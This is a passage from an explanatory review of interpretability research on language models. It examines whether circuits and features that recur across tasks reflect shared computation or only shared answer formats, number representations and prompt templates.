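But that information could still be just the answer. If a feature promotes "St. Paul", amplifying it will make "St. Paul" more likely on any prompt, whether or not the model is working out a capital. Swaps that left the answer's features alone are therefore more informative. Changing only the features labelled with the state gave the right capital in 24.1% of US swaps, compared with 19.8% for the capital's features and 8.3% for the city's. In the books domain, changing only the book's features gave the right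 author in 63.3% of swaps, compared with 10.0% for the author's. The model seems to have often used the intermediate concept to reach the answer.

However, the labels do not completely separate concepts from outputs. When the researchers amplified the features for Michigan's capital, they included a "Say (Lansing)" group, and the features for a state may also include some that promote its name. In one failed swap, the researchers tried to change the founder of Microsoft to Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, by amplifying the features for Oculus. The model gave "Rift", an Oculus product, a probability of about 55%. The features evidently promoted words associated with Oculus without leading the model to its founder. A better test would amplify the same features in prompts about different facts, such as a state's capital and its largest city, and check that the answers differ as they should.

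### Counting evidence and answering yes or no

Tasks that look very different can raise the same ambiguity if they share an answer format. Li and colleagues tested whether attention heads found with meaningless symbols also matter for ordinary language. Their symbolic prompts contained 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. In one pair of prompts, the first had 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and the second had the reverse. Each prompt then asked for one of two words, such as "various" or "successful". Neither word was correct, but the model's preference changed with the counts.

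Let Δ be that change in preference, measured as a difference in logits. For a set of heads H, the share of the effect that ablation removes is

shrink(H) = 1 − |Δ after ablating H| / |Δ|

The researchers selected small sets of heads with high shrink that could also reproduce the effect when patched from one count to the other. In Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 heads, sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 66% to 92% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols.

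In the language task, the model read sixteen reports about something that could be in one of two states and had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. For example, "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support the item being open. Each state word occurred eight times, so counting words was not enough. The researchers also asked every question in both directions, so that always answering "yes" would be wrong half the time. The model answered 77% of the questions correctly.

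Li and colleagues then selected eight heads using only symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers, and tested the effect of ablating them on the language task. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Ablating eight heads selected on language prompts lowered accuracy by 15.2 points. In a later version of the experiment with three models, ablating the heads selected on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by between 4.9 and 8.6 points.

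These heads matter for both tasks, but both tasks involve weighing two quantities and answering "yes" or "no". The heads might do the weighing, or they might turn a preference the model has already formed into a "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues say their results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

To audit different answer words, they repeated the symbolic experiment with seven pairs. Besides various/successful, these included yes/no, the letters A and B, the digits 1 and 0, and everyday words such as "cat" and "dog". The audit gives some indication of whether the heads only count symbols. If they did, the choice of words should make little difference. The table gives results for three of the pairs. "Original heads" are those selected with various/successful, and "new heads" are those selected with the pair itself.

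| Answer words | Effect removed by original heads | Effect removed by new heads | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 77% | 81% | 0.61 |
| A/B | 70% | 86% | 0.39 |
| cat/dog | 38% | 64% | 0.24 |

Random heads removed only about 5% to 8%, so the original heads kept a good part of their influence even with cat/dog. Yet most of the selected heads changed with the words. Noise in the selection probably explains only some of this change. When Li and colleagues repeated the selection with the same words and newly shuffled symbols, the overlap was at least 0.56, compared with 0.24 for cat/dog. The heads therefore seem to include some that carry the count to many answers and others that matter only for certain words.

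The close match between yes/no and various/successful is mildly encouraging for the language result, since it means many of the heads are not specific to the words "yes" and "no". But the audit used only symbolic prompts. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could select heads on symbolic prompts with one pair of words and ablate them on language prompts that call for a different pair.

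### Choosing an option and naming its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then find the letter next to it. Three of the six tasks that Li and Subramani compared were multiple-choice, so the circuits for those three could overlap only because they all involve naming a letter.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) identified separate attention heads for the content and the letter of multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model. Content-gatherer heads attend to the end of the correct option's text, while correct-letter heads attend to its letter. The paper did not determine how content-gatherer heads select which text to attend to. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a similar division, but the decision heads it identifies attend mainly to the text of the options, unlike Chinchilla's correct-letter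 heads.

The two steps also happen at different points in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave four-option questions to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict the winning option from the residual stream. In the middle layers, a probe could already do this at the line break after the last option, before "Answer: (". At the tokens of "Answer: (", the winner became easy to read only in later layers.

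In ordinary multiple-choice questions the first option is always A, so a probe that predicts A might be detecting either the letter or the position. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while keeping the option texts in the same order, without retraining the probes. After the last option, the probes still identified the position of the winning text but failed to predict its new letter. Near the answer, they predicted the new letter but failed to identify the position. The model apparently selects an option first and attaches the letter later.

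However, patching the part of the residual stream that the probe used had almost no effect at the end of the options and a large effect at the final "(". So the early signal is present, but changing it there barely affects which letter the model chooses. A separate signal for whether each option was correct transferred better between options with the same letter than between options with the same text, which suggests that letters already play some role before the answer.

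An analysis restricted to the last token will mostly find the later step, and Wong and colleagues warn that it can miss the earlier decision. The same heads could then appear in circuits for chemistry and history questions because both are answered with a letter, even if the model chose the options in unrelated ways.

The same issue affects a study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) uses 100 questions with numerical answers, each with nine lettered options that include the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine precedes each question and includes one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same length in tokens replaces the number. The readout is the difference in logits between the correct letter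 and the anchor's letter.

The options are the same with and without the anchor, and their order varies, so a preference for a particular letter cannot explain the effect. Units that respond only to the format should have similar activations in both prompts, so comparing the prompts should remove most of them.

Owusu and colleagues then compared the circuits for low and high anchors in four models, using the top 5% of connections. The overlap between the two circuits (Jaccard index) was 0.49 to 0.55, compared with about 0.026 expected by chance. At various sizes, the circuit for one kind of anchor recovered almost as much of the other kind's effect as the other kind's own circuit did. Owusu and colleagues infer that the two kinds of anchor share a pathway.

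Such a pathway could be specific to the influence of an irrelevant number, or it could carry any change of preference to the answer letters. The controls remove units that are equally active in both prompts, but they would not remove a head that outputs the preferred letter, because its activity changes with the preference, whatever the cause. To rule out this more general role, the researchers would need to compare the anchoring circuits with a circuit for another influence on the same questions, such as a misleading hint without a number. Owusu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for open-ended estimates, and the answer format does affect the behaviour itself. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, both anchors pulled the estimate in the expected direction for 66% of questions with nine options, but for only 2% with two.

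### Whether producing a format is also reuse

Some output features are examples of reusable computation rather than alternatives to it. Finding the letter next to a chosen option is an operation that takes an option and returns its letter, whatever the subject. If a model uses the same heads to do this in chemistry and history, it is reusing computation in the ordinary sense. GPT-2's mover heads, which copy a name in one task and a colour in another, are a similar case.

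*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this reply. It examines cues that lead a model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that one option is correct. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on seven heads reversed 80% of the changes caused by suggested answers. The same circuit served several types of cue. Heads selected without using one type still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by that type in the two models tested. Heads that attend to the suggested letter were also present in models without post-training, so the mechanism seems to come from pretraining.

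The heads appear to have a reusable function, carrying information from many kinds of cue to an answer letter. But the circuit played only a modest role in sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, when the answers were free-form. The heads are therefore not a general mechanism for giving in to suggestions.

An operation that handles the answer's format should recur across subjects that share that format, and largely disappear when the same questions call for a free-form answer. An operation that works out the content should remain when the format changes. This distinction is harder to draw in arithmetic, because a neuron that represents the result of a sum could help calculate the result, help output it, or both.

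## Features that represent numbers

Arithmetic prompts all contain numbers, which is a more basic similarity than the form of their answers. A model presumably has some way of representing 36, whether the number appears in a sum or a street address. Features for 36 could therefore appear in the graphs for both kinds of prompt, even though only the sum requires a calculation.

A model could represent a number in several ways, and could use more than one at once. It could represent the number's size, with a value that grows steadily from 0 to 99. It could represent each digit separately, so that the representations of 36 and 96 overlap in the last digit and those of 36 and 37 overlap in the first. Some properties are periodic: the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, and whether a number is even repeats every 2. The remainder after dividing n by T is written n mod T, so n mod 10 is the last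 digit of n, and n mod 2 is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones.

### Why periodic features looked like arithmetic

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied a version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition. It answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", they measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of each candidate answer. Many layers favoured numbers close to 108. Others favoured numbers at regular intervals. For example, one MLP block raised the scores of all the even numbers.

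A Fourier transform breaks a pattern like this into waves. The short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, while the long ones formed a broad hump around the answer. The sum of just five waves was highest at 108.

Removing waves from the layers' outputs caused the expected errors. Without the long waves in the MLP blocks, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

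The same waves were already present in the model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer runs. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on sums from scratch, it reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when given the embeddings of a pre-trained model. They concluded that models learn periodic features from ordinary text and use them to add. The training experiment is weaker evidence than the filtering because the embeddings contain much else about numbers besides waves.

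Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for individual digits. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to 999, so nothing in the token for 375 shows that its middle digit is 7. They trained probes to place each digit d on a circle of its own, at the point

circle(d) = [cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)]

On numbers absent from their training data, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. A similar probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time.

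Llama's mistakes also suggest that it represents digits separately. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. When it had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units and 8% if they differed in the hundreds. If it had compared only magnitudes, the pairs that differed in the units should have been much harder, because those numbers are closer together.

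To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would match the intended one 0.1% of the time. The experiment shows that the digits affect which number the model writes. It doesn't show that they take part in addition, because a model can answer "375 + 0 =" by copying 375.

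### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined magnitude and periodic features in one description. They modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry grows with the number, and each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle. A point that moves around a circle and along a line traces a helix.

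Circles are convenient for addition because the model only needs to add angles. On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36 degrees, so a number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and a number ending in 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position for numbers ending in 5. Nanda and colleagues had described this "Clock" algorithm in 2023 in a small model trained on addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

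The main test was a form of activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum a′ + b, replaced the activation for a′ with the helix's value for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer, a + b, rose. For comparison, they patched in the real activation for a, and also a version that kept only the nine directions along which the activations varied most. The helix also has nine entries. The table gives the rise in logit at the best layer.

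| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, patching in the fitted helix has most of the effect of patching in the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. This result is much better evidence than the "375 + 0" case, since the model has to combine the patched number with b to reach the new answer.

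The other rows show that the same representation matters for several operations, though not equally. The helix's poor result on x − a = 0 is odd, because the answer is just a. The model must also represent numbers in some way that the helix does not capture.

The evidence for the Clock algorithm itself is less complete. Activations at the end of the prompt fit a helix for the sum a + b, and GPT-J's MLP blocks 14 to 18 seem to build that helix from those for a and b. To do this by rotation, the blocks would need to calculate something like

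cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in the model. They have good evidence for how the model represents the numbers before and after the addition, but the step between might work differently, for example through many neurons that each apply a simple rule.

### Spikes in models that cannot read the last digit

The four authors of the 2024 study on Fourier features later returned to the subject with a fifth researcher and found a problem with using periodicity as evidence. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, measured the periods in number embeddings with the transform

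F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

where e(n) is the embedding of n and the sum runs over the N numbers from 0 to N − 1. N was usually 1,000. The frequency ν is the number of cycles per step, so a pattern of period 10 has ν = 1/10. The squared length of F(ν) is the power at that frequency, and a spike at period T is a peak in power at 1/T compared with nearby frequencies.

Every system tested that was trained on ordinary text had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These included transformers, the design behind GPT-2, Llama and most other language models, but also GloVe and FastText, which assign each word a fixed vector and do no calculation. The spikes also appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, so the counts rise and fall with a period of 10.

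A spike shows that an embedding contains a periodic pattern, but not that a later layer could read the last digit from it. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict n mod T from e(n). Neurons also work from weighted sums of their inputs, so a linear probe gives a rough idea of what they could pick up directly. The researchers scored the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

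κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa is 0% for a probe at chance and 100% for a perfect one. The next comparison covered three models trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer with about 300 million parameters. The other two were a Gated DeltaNet, which is a recent design, and an LSTM, which is an older one. Both carry a running memory through the text, but in different ways.

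At T = 10, kappa was 85% for the transformer, so the probe identified the last digit of about 87% of numbers. Kappa was 78% for the Gated DeltaNet and at chance for the LSTM, although the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer did.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove in a two-part theorem that this can happen. The numbers are grouped into T classes by n mod T, and Φ_T is the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T.

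- If Φ_T is zero, all the classes have the same average embedding, and the probe can do no better than chance.
- For any T, and for any amount of power, there are embeddings with at least that much power on which every linear classifier is arbitrarily close to chance.

A spike is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the classes to be linearly separable. Φ_T depends only on how far apart the class averages are, while the probe's success also depends on how widely the numbers in each class are spread around their average.

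The proof uses a simple code in which each embedding is a single number:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

When T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the tens digit of each number from 0 to 99. Setting A = 1 gives e(36) = 6 + 3B.

If B = 0.01, numbers ending in 6 have embeddings between 6 and 6.09, and numbers ending in 7 have embeddings between 7 and 7.09. The ranges for different last digits don't overlap, so nine cutoffs are enough to identify the last digit of any number.

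If B = 1, the embedding is the sum of the two digits, so 27, 36, 45 and 90 all have the embedding 9. There are only 19 possible values, from 0 to 18, and a classifier has to give the same answer for all the numbers that share a value. Those numbers all end in different digits, so the classifier can be right about at most one of them. So no classifier, linear or otherwise, can get more than 19 of the 100 numbers right.

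Yet the class averages are equally far apart in both cases, because the average embedding of numbers ending in r is r + 4.5B, and neighbouring averages differ by 1 whatever B is. The power at ν = 1/10 is also the same, at about 262. With B = 1, the power is only about 3 at ν = 9/100 and 2 at ν = 11/100, so the spectrum has a sharp spike at period 10 even though the last digit mostly can't be recovered.

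If B = 10, the embedding is n itself. A linear classifier is again limited to 19%, but a more flexible one could recover every digit. A linear probe that performs at chance therefore shows only that a weighted sum cannot extract the information, which may still be present.

The LSTM resembles the case with large B. Its ratio of variation between classes to variation within them, measured along the direction that best separates last digits, was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Adding connections that let each layer's input bypass the layer raised the LSTM's kappa to 39%, so its design was part of the problem.

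### Where readable digits come from

Fu and colleagues also changed the training data to find out what makes the last digit readable, training the same transformer each time with different restrictions or altered text.

| Training condition | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77% |
| Text split into windows of 64 tokens | 72% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45% |
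| Text split into windows of two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers replaced with a sequence from other documents | 29% |
| Each number drawn at random from the overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes remained in every condition, including the last, where a number has no relation to the words or numbers around it. The overall frequencies of numbers are therefore enough to produce spikes, but a readable last digit requires information from context.

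A model can learn to represent numbers from text that contains no arithmetic. When the model could see only one number at a time, it could not learn from sums such as 36 + 59 = 95, yet the probe still identified about half of the last digits. The model could presumably learn from the words that tend to surround prices, dates or round numbers. This is strong evidence for the explanation that such features represent numbers, since even a clear feature for "ends in 6" could have come largely from text without calculations.

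Training on addition can also make digits readable. With sums of up to nine digits, the model processes numbers in chunks of three digits, and each chunk of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

This makes it useful for the model to represent remainders, and the probes were nearly perfect at T = 2, 5 and 10. When every number was a single token, the probes stayed near chance. One of these models still learned to answer new sums, apparently without a readable last digit in its embeddings. Digits can therefore appear in a model that hasn't learned from sums, and they probably don't have to be readable in the embeddings for a model to learn addition.

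Digits in large language models can still be useful under the theorem. In eight pre-trained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, kappa was above 98% at T = 2, 5 and 10, so the models in which researchers usually trace circuits probably have readable last digits. Fu and colleagues also found that a model trained on the original text later learned addition faster than one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But random numbers damage everything the model could learn about numbers from context, so the last digit may not explain the whole difference.

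The theorem undermines the inference from a periodic spectrum to a claim about modular arithmetic. The same objection does not apply to Zhou and colleagues' filters or the helix patches, because those experiments changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its answers.

### A number circuit for one kind of prompt

Interventions that show a model uses a number may show this only for certain prompts. In the Greater Than task, for example, GPT-2 has to complete the end year of a war with a year later than the start. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7% for GPT-2 Small.

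Path patching revealed a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads move information about the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLP blocks then raise the logits of later years. Each neuron does only part of the comparison, raising the logits of some years and lowering those of others. Adding up the contributions of the ten most important neurons in one block gives a rough version of "greater than".

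Hanna and colleagues checked the circuit by giving the rest of the model a prompt whose start year ended in 01, while the circuit's own connections received the real year. The score was still 72.7%. When they instead gave the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the real year, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task and nearly sufficient.

The circuit also works on some other prompts. With only the circuit intact, GPT-2 kept 98.8% of its performance on sentences saying that something started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on price ranges such as "from $ 1732 to $ 17". On a list of increasing years, it kept only 67.8%, and adding an MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

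But two other results don't fit a general operation for comparing numbers. If the prompt says that a war *ended* in 1732 and asks when it started, GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. If the prompt is "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 uses other heads and blocks and repeats 32, although the circuit would give a right answer. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

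The researchers also found that the activations at the end of the prompt lay in order of the start year. Removing the dimensions that contained this ordering changed performance very little, even though it seems like the structure a comparison would need. When they removed all the information about the year that a linear probe could extract from the heads' outputs, the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

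### The same task with transcoder features

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis using the 589,824 features of a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small. The researchers built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected its most influential features, and calculated which end years each feature promoted for about 100 start years.

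Some features looked relevant to the comparison but were more specialised than the description "greater than" suggests. One was active only when the start year was between 6 and 14, and mainly promoted end years from 10 to 30. Another contributed only when the start year was 11. A third promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would still have promoted 62 after a start year of 90.

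The graph also included features with the periods known from addition. One promoted even numbers when the start year was odd, one promoted multiples of 5, and one promoted numbers ending in 2 when the start year ended in 1. None of these properties determines whether a year comes after 1711, but the feature for even numbers was still the sixth most influential of 146 for the output 20. If the same features appeared in a graph for a sum, a reader could easily mistake them for parts of an addition circuit.

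Some of these features may not represent numbers. In ordinary text, the feature for even numbers was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, and that going from an odd number to an even one is a special case. The feature for years above 60 also looked different in ordinary text, where it was most active before the larger years in a list of dates. A label based on one template can therefore be too narrow or wrong.

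These features come from the graph for a single prompt. The researchers calculated the features' direct effects on the logits but did not intervene on them in GPT-2. The causal evidence in this task is for the heads and MLP blocks that Hanna and colleagues tested, and we don't know how much each feature contributes to the effect of those components.

A number feature that recurs across graphs is good evidence that the model represents some property of numbers, but not that a calculation uses that property. Researchers can help test this by patching in a different number and checking whether the answer changes as the calculation predicts, as it did with the helix for addition. Even if it does, the feature may only supply an input, since "ends in 6" would be just as useful for subtraction. A feature that does part of the adding should depend on both numbers at once, as Haiku's lookup-table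 feature does.

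## Features tied to the prompt template

Most circuit studies use prompts generated from templates. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of prompts with known answers, and they keep corresponding words at the same positions, so researchers can patch activations from one prompt into another. But every prompt also shares the template's fixed words. If the template has a sentence that starts with "Then", a feature that responds to "Then" at the start of a sentence will be active on all the prompts, whatever names or numbers the researcher inserts.

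Some of these features may contribute nothing to the answer, like the recurring features that Li and Subramani ablated with no loss of accuracy. Others may be essential. In "John gave a ring to", the fixed words "gave" and "to" indicate that a recipient comes next, and a model that did not detect this would have no basis for producing a name.

### What a corrupted prompt cancels

Whether a template feature ends up in a circuit depends on how the researcher looks for the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used templates that give pairs of prompts like this one:

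- Clean: "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a ring to"
- Corrupted: "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Anna gave a ring to"

The answer to the clean prompt is Mary, because John is the one giving. The corrupted prompt doesn't favour either of them.

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the first sentence are the same whether "John" or "Anna" comes later, and patching them between the two runs changes nothing. Activations can differ from the changed name onwards. But a feature that is active on the last "to" because a recipient should come next will probably be about equally active in both runs, while a feature for repeated names is active on the second "John" and inactive on "Anna".

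The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The weight is how much one unit of activation adds to the logit of "Mary". The contribution in an attribution graph is the clean activation times the weight, and the estimated effect of patching is the change in activation times the weight.

| Feature | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Weight | Contribution in graph | Effect of patching |
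|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence opens with "Then" | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A recipient is due | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| This name is a repeat | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The recipient feature has the largest contribution in the graph, and it would recur in the graphs for all prompts with this ending. Patching would not detect it. Both results are right because the model needs the feature to produce a name, but the feature doesn't help it choose Mary over John.

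A corrupted prompt therefore removes much of the recurrence that comes from fixed words. The remaining circuit can still depend on the template, because the model may handle the names differently when the wording around them changes.

### Two groups of circuits for one grammatical task

Wu and colleagues looked for such differences in subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue the start of a sentence with a singular or plural verb. They used 15 templates, with prompts such as "The teacher from the shops" and "The teachers that the parent". The corrupted prompt changes only whether the relevant noun is singular or plural.

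To score the connections between units, they replaced EAP-IG with a related measure called conductance. Instead of multiplying the total change in an activation by an average gradient, conductance adds up the effect of each small step between the corrupted and clean prompts:

score = Σ_k (a_(k+1) − a_k) · ∂M/∂a_k

where a_k is the activation at step k and M is the measured output. If an activation changes mostly where the output is insensitive to it, EAP-IG gives it too much credit, and conductance avoids this. Across repeated samples from one template, circuits found with conductance agreed with each other at least as well as those found with EAP-IG.

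Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 Small. They made the circuits large enough to miss the full model's effect by less than 20% on average. The circuits fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. They also found that circuits depended on the template in indirect object identification and in Pythia-160M.

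The split may depend on where the changed noun appears. In six of the 15 templates it is the last word, so the information about its grammatical number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine it comes earlier, and attention heads have to move that information forward. GPT-2 could then apply the same grammar rule in both cases but need different connections. This explanation is a guess, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to determine which templates share a circuit.

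They also tested a circuit from one prompt on another. The prompts were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 connections, and their Jaccard index of 0.126 means they shared 164. This overlap is small, but about ten times what would be expected by chance. The table shows the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones.

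| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The negative score shows that the senators circuit failed to transfer, but it does not establish Wu and colleagues' interpretation that the circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which presumably favours the wrong verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would also get a negative score. Transfer in the other direction mostly worked, despite the small overlap.

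The researchers had hoped that sparse models, in which training sets most of the weights to zero, might merge the circuits for different templates. They tested code-trained models on closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and on continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But the overlap between the two tasks also rose. The sparser models may be using the same units for more purposes, so the increased overlap between templates isn't good evidence of a single procedure for each task.

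Wu and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for any task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Their results on agreement don't settle this. The 15 templates produced only two main groups, and if most new templates joined existing groups, a few circuits might cover most phrasings. Two circuits with different connections may also perform the same function.

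### Families of prompts in indirect object identification

Corrupted prompts make templates harder to compare, because the change may appear at a different place in each one. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt.

The method is to start with the heads that directly affect the logit of the correct answer and find out why each one attends to a particular token. For example, a head at the end of a 20-token prompt might put 60% of its attention on "Mary".

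1. Break the head's attention calculation into a set of directions. Each direction is a channel through which earlier parts of the model can influence where the head attends.
2. Split the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote along each direction. Each of these pieces is a candidate signal.
3. Score every signal by its effect on the attention to "Mary", taking into account that all the tokens compete for the head's attention.
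4. Remove the highest-scoring signals one by one until the attention falls below 2.5 divided by the number of tokens, here 12.5%. The removed signals are the explanation for this head.
5. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote those signals.

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 indirect-object prompts from 15 wordings and two orders of names, with 100 prompts for each combination. The recipient is named either first, as in "Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave", or second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave". The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by overlap.

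In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split clearly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2-2B, name order and wording had only weak effects, and circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for different templates.

This is good evidence that the models themselves process templates differently. There were no corrupted prompts to create the differences, and if the tracing method had imposed the groups, we would expect GPT-2 and Pythia to show the same ones. We also can't assume that a control for wording in one model will remove template effects in another.

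The groups were most distinct when Franco and colleagues compared both the connections and the directions of the signals along them. They were less distinct when the comparison covered only which heads and blocks appeared. A component can therefore appear in both groups but receive different information in each. For GPT-2, they took the most typical circuit from each group and compared the signals entering each head.

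- Head 9 in layer 5 received nearly the same signals for both orders of names.
- A head in layer 3 in one circuit received signals much like those of a head in layer 4 in the other.
- Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the recipient's name to the output, appeared in both circuits but received very different signals.

The third result seems to come from how GPT-2 identifies the recipient. When Kelly comes second, four heads add a signal to her name that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and the copying head attends to the name that matches. Justin comes first, so this signal would identify the wrong person. Signals for more general kinds of parallel structure identify him instead.

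The account of Kelly and Justin is less well supported than the split itself. A language model labelled each signal based on texts in which the signal was strong, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a test of whether the label fitted those texts better than random ones. A stronger test would insert the signals for one order into prompts with the other order and check whether the copying head then copied the wrong name.

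Circuits in separate groups can also have a lot in common. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia circuits for two wordings, one about people working at a place and one about people commuting to it. The circuits belonged to different groups, but most of their signals matched almost one to one, in the same heads. Grouping shows that circuits for the same wording are more alike than circuits for different wordings, but the difference between groups may still be small.

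### Circuits named after their datasets

Researchers usually find a task's circuit by averaging each connection's scores over a dataset and keeping the connections with the highest averages. If the dataset contains several templates that the model handles differently, this method could combine several circuits into one.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that this can happen, using a mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each task and for an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of connections each time. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on both tasks, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces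 the full model's preference for the right answer.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works well on both tasks, while each single-task circuit fails on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, with little sign of a more general mechanism.

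Averaging scores across tasks can put connections that matter for only one task into a single circuit. Suppose a connection scores 0.8 on every sum and 0 on every question about boxes. Its average over an equal mix of the two is 0.4, still far above the averages of the many connections that matter for neither task. Measuring faithfulness doesn't reveal the mixture, because it tests whether the circuit contains the connections each prompt requires, and the extra ones may do no harm.

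This result is about the analysis, since the researchers chose tasks they had reason to think the model handled separately. But it matters for any circuit named after a dataset. An "addition circuit" found on sums written in symbols and in words could be one shared mechanism or two separate ones, and high faithfulness on the whole dataset would not show which. If a feature from that circuit also appeared in a circuit for another task, it might have come from only one of the two formats.

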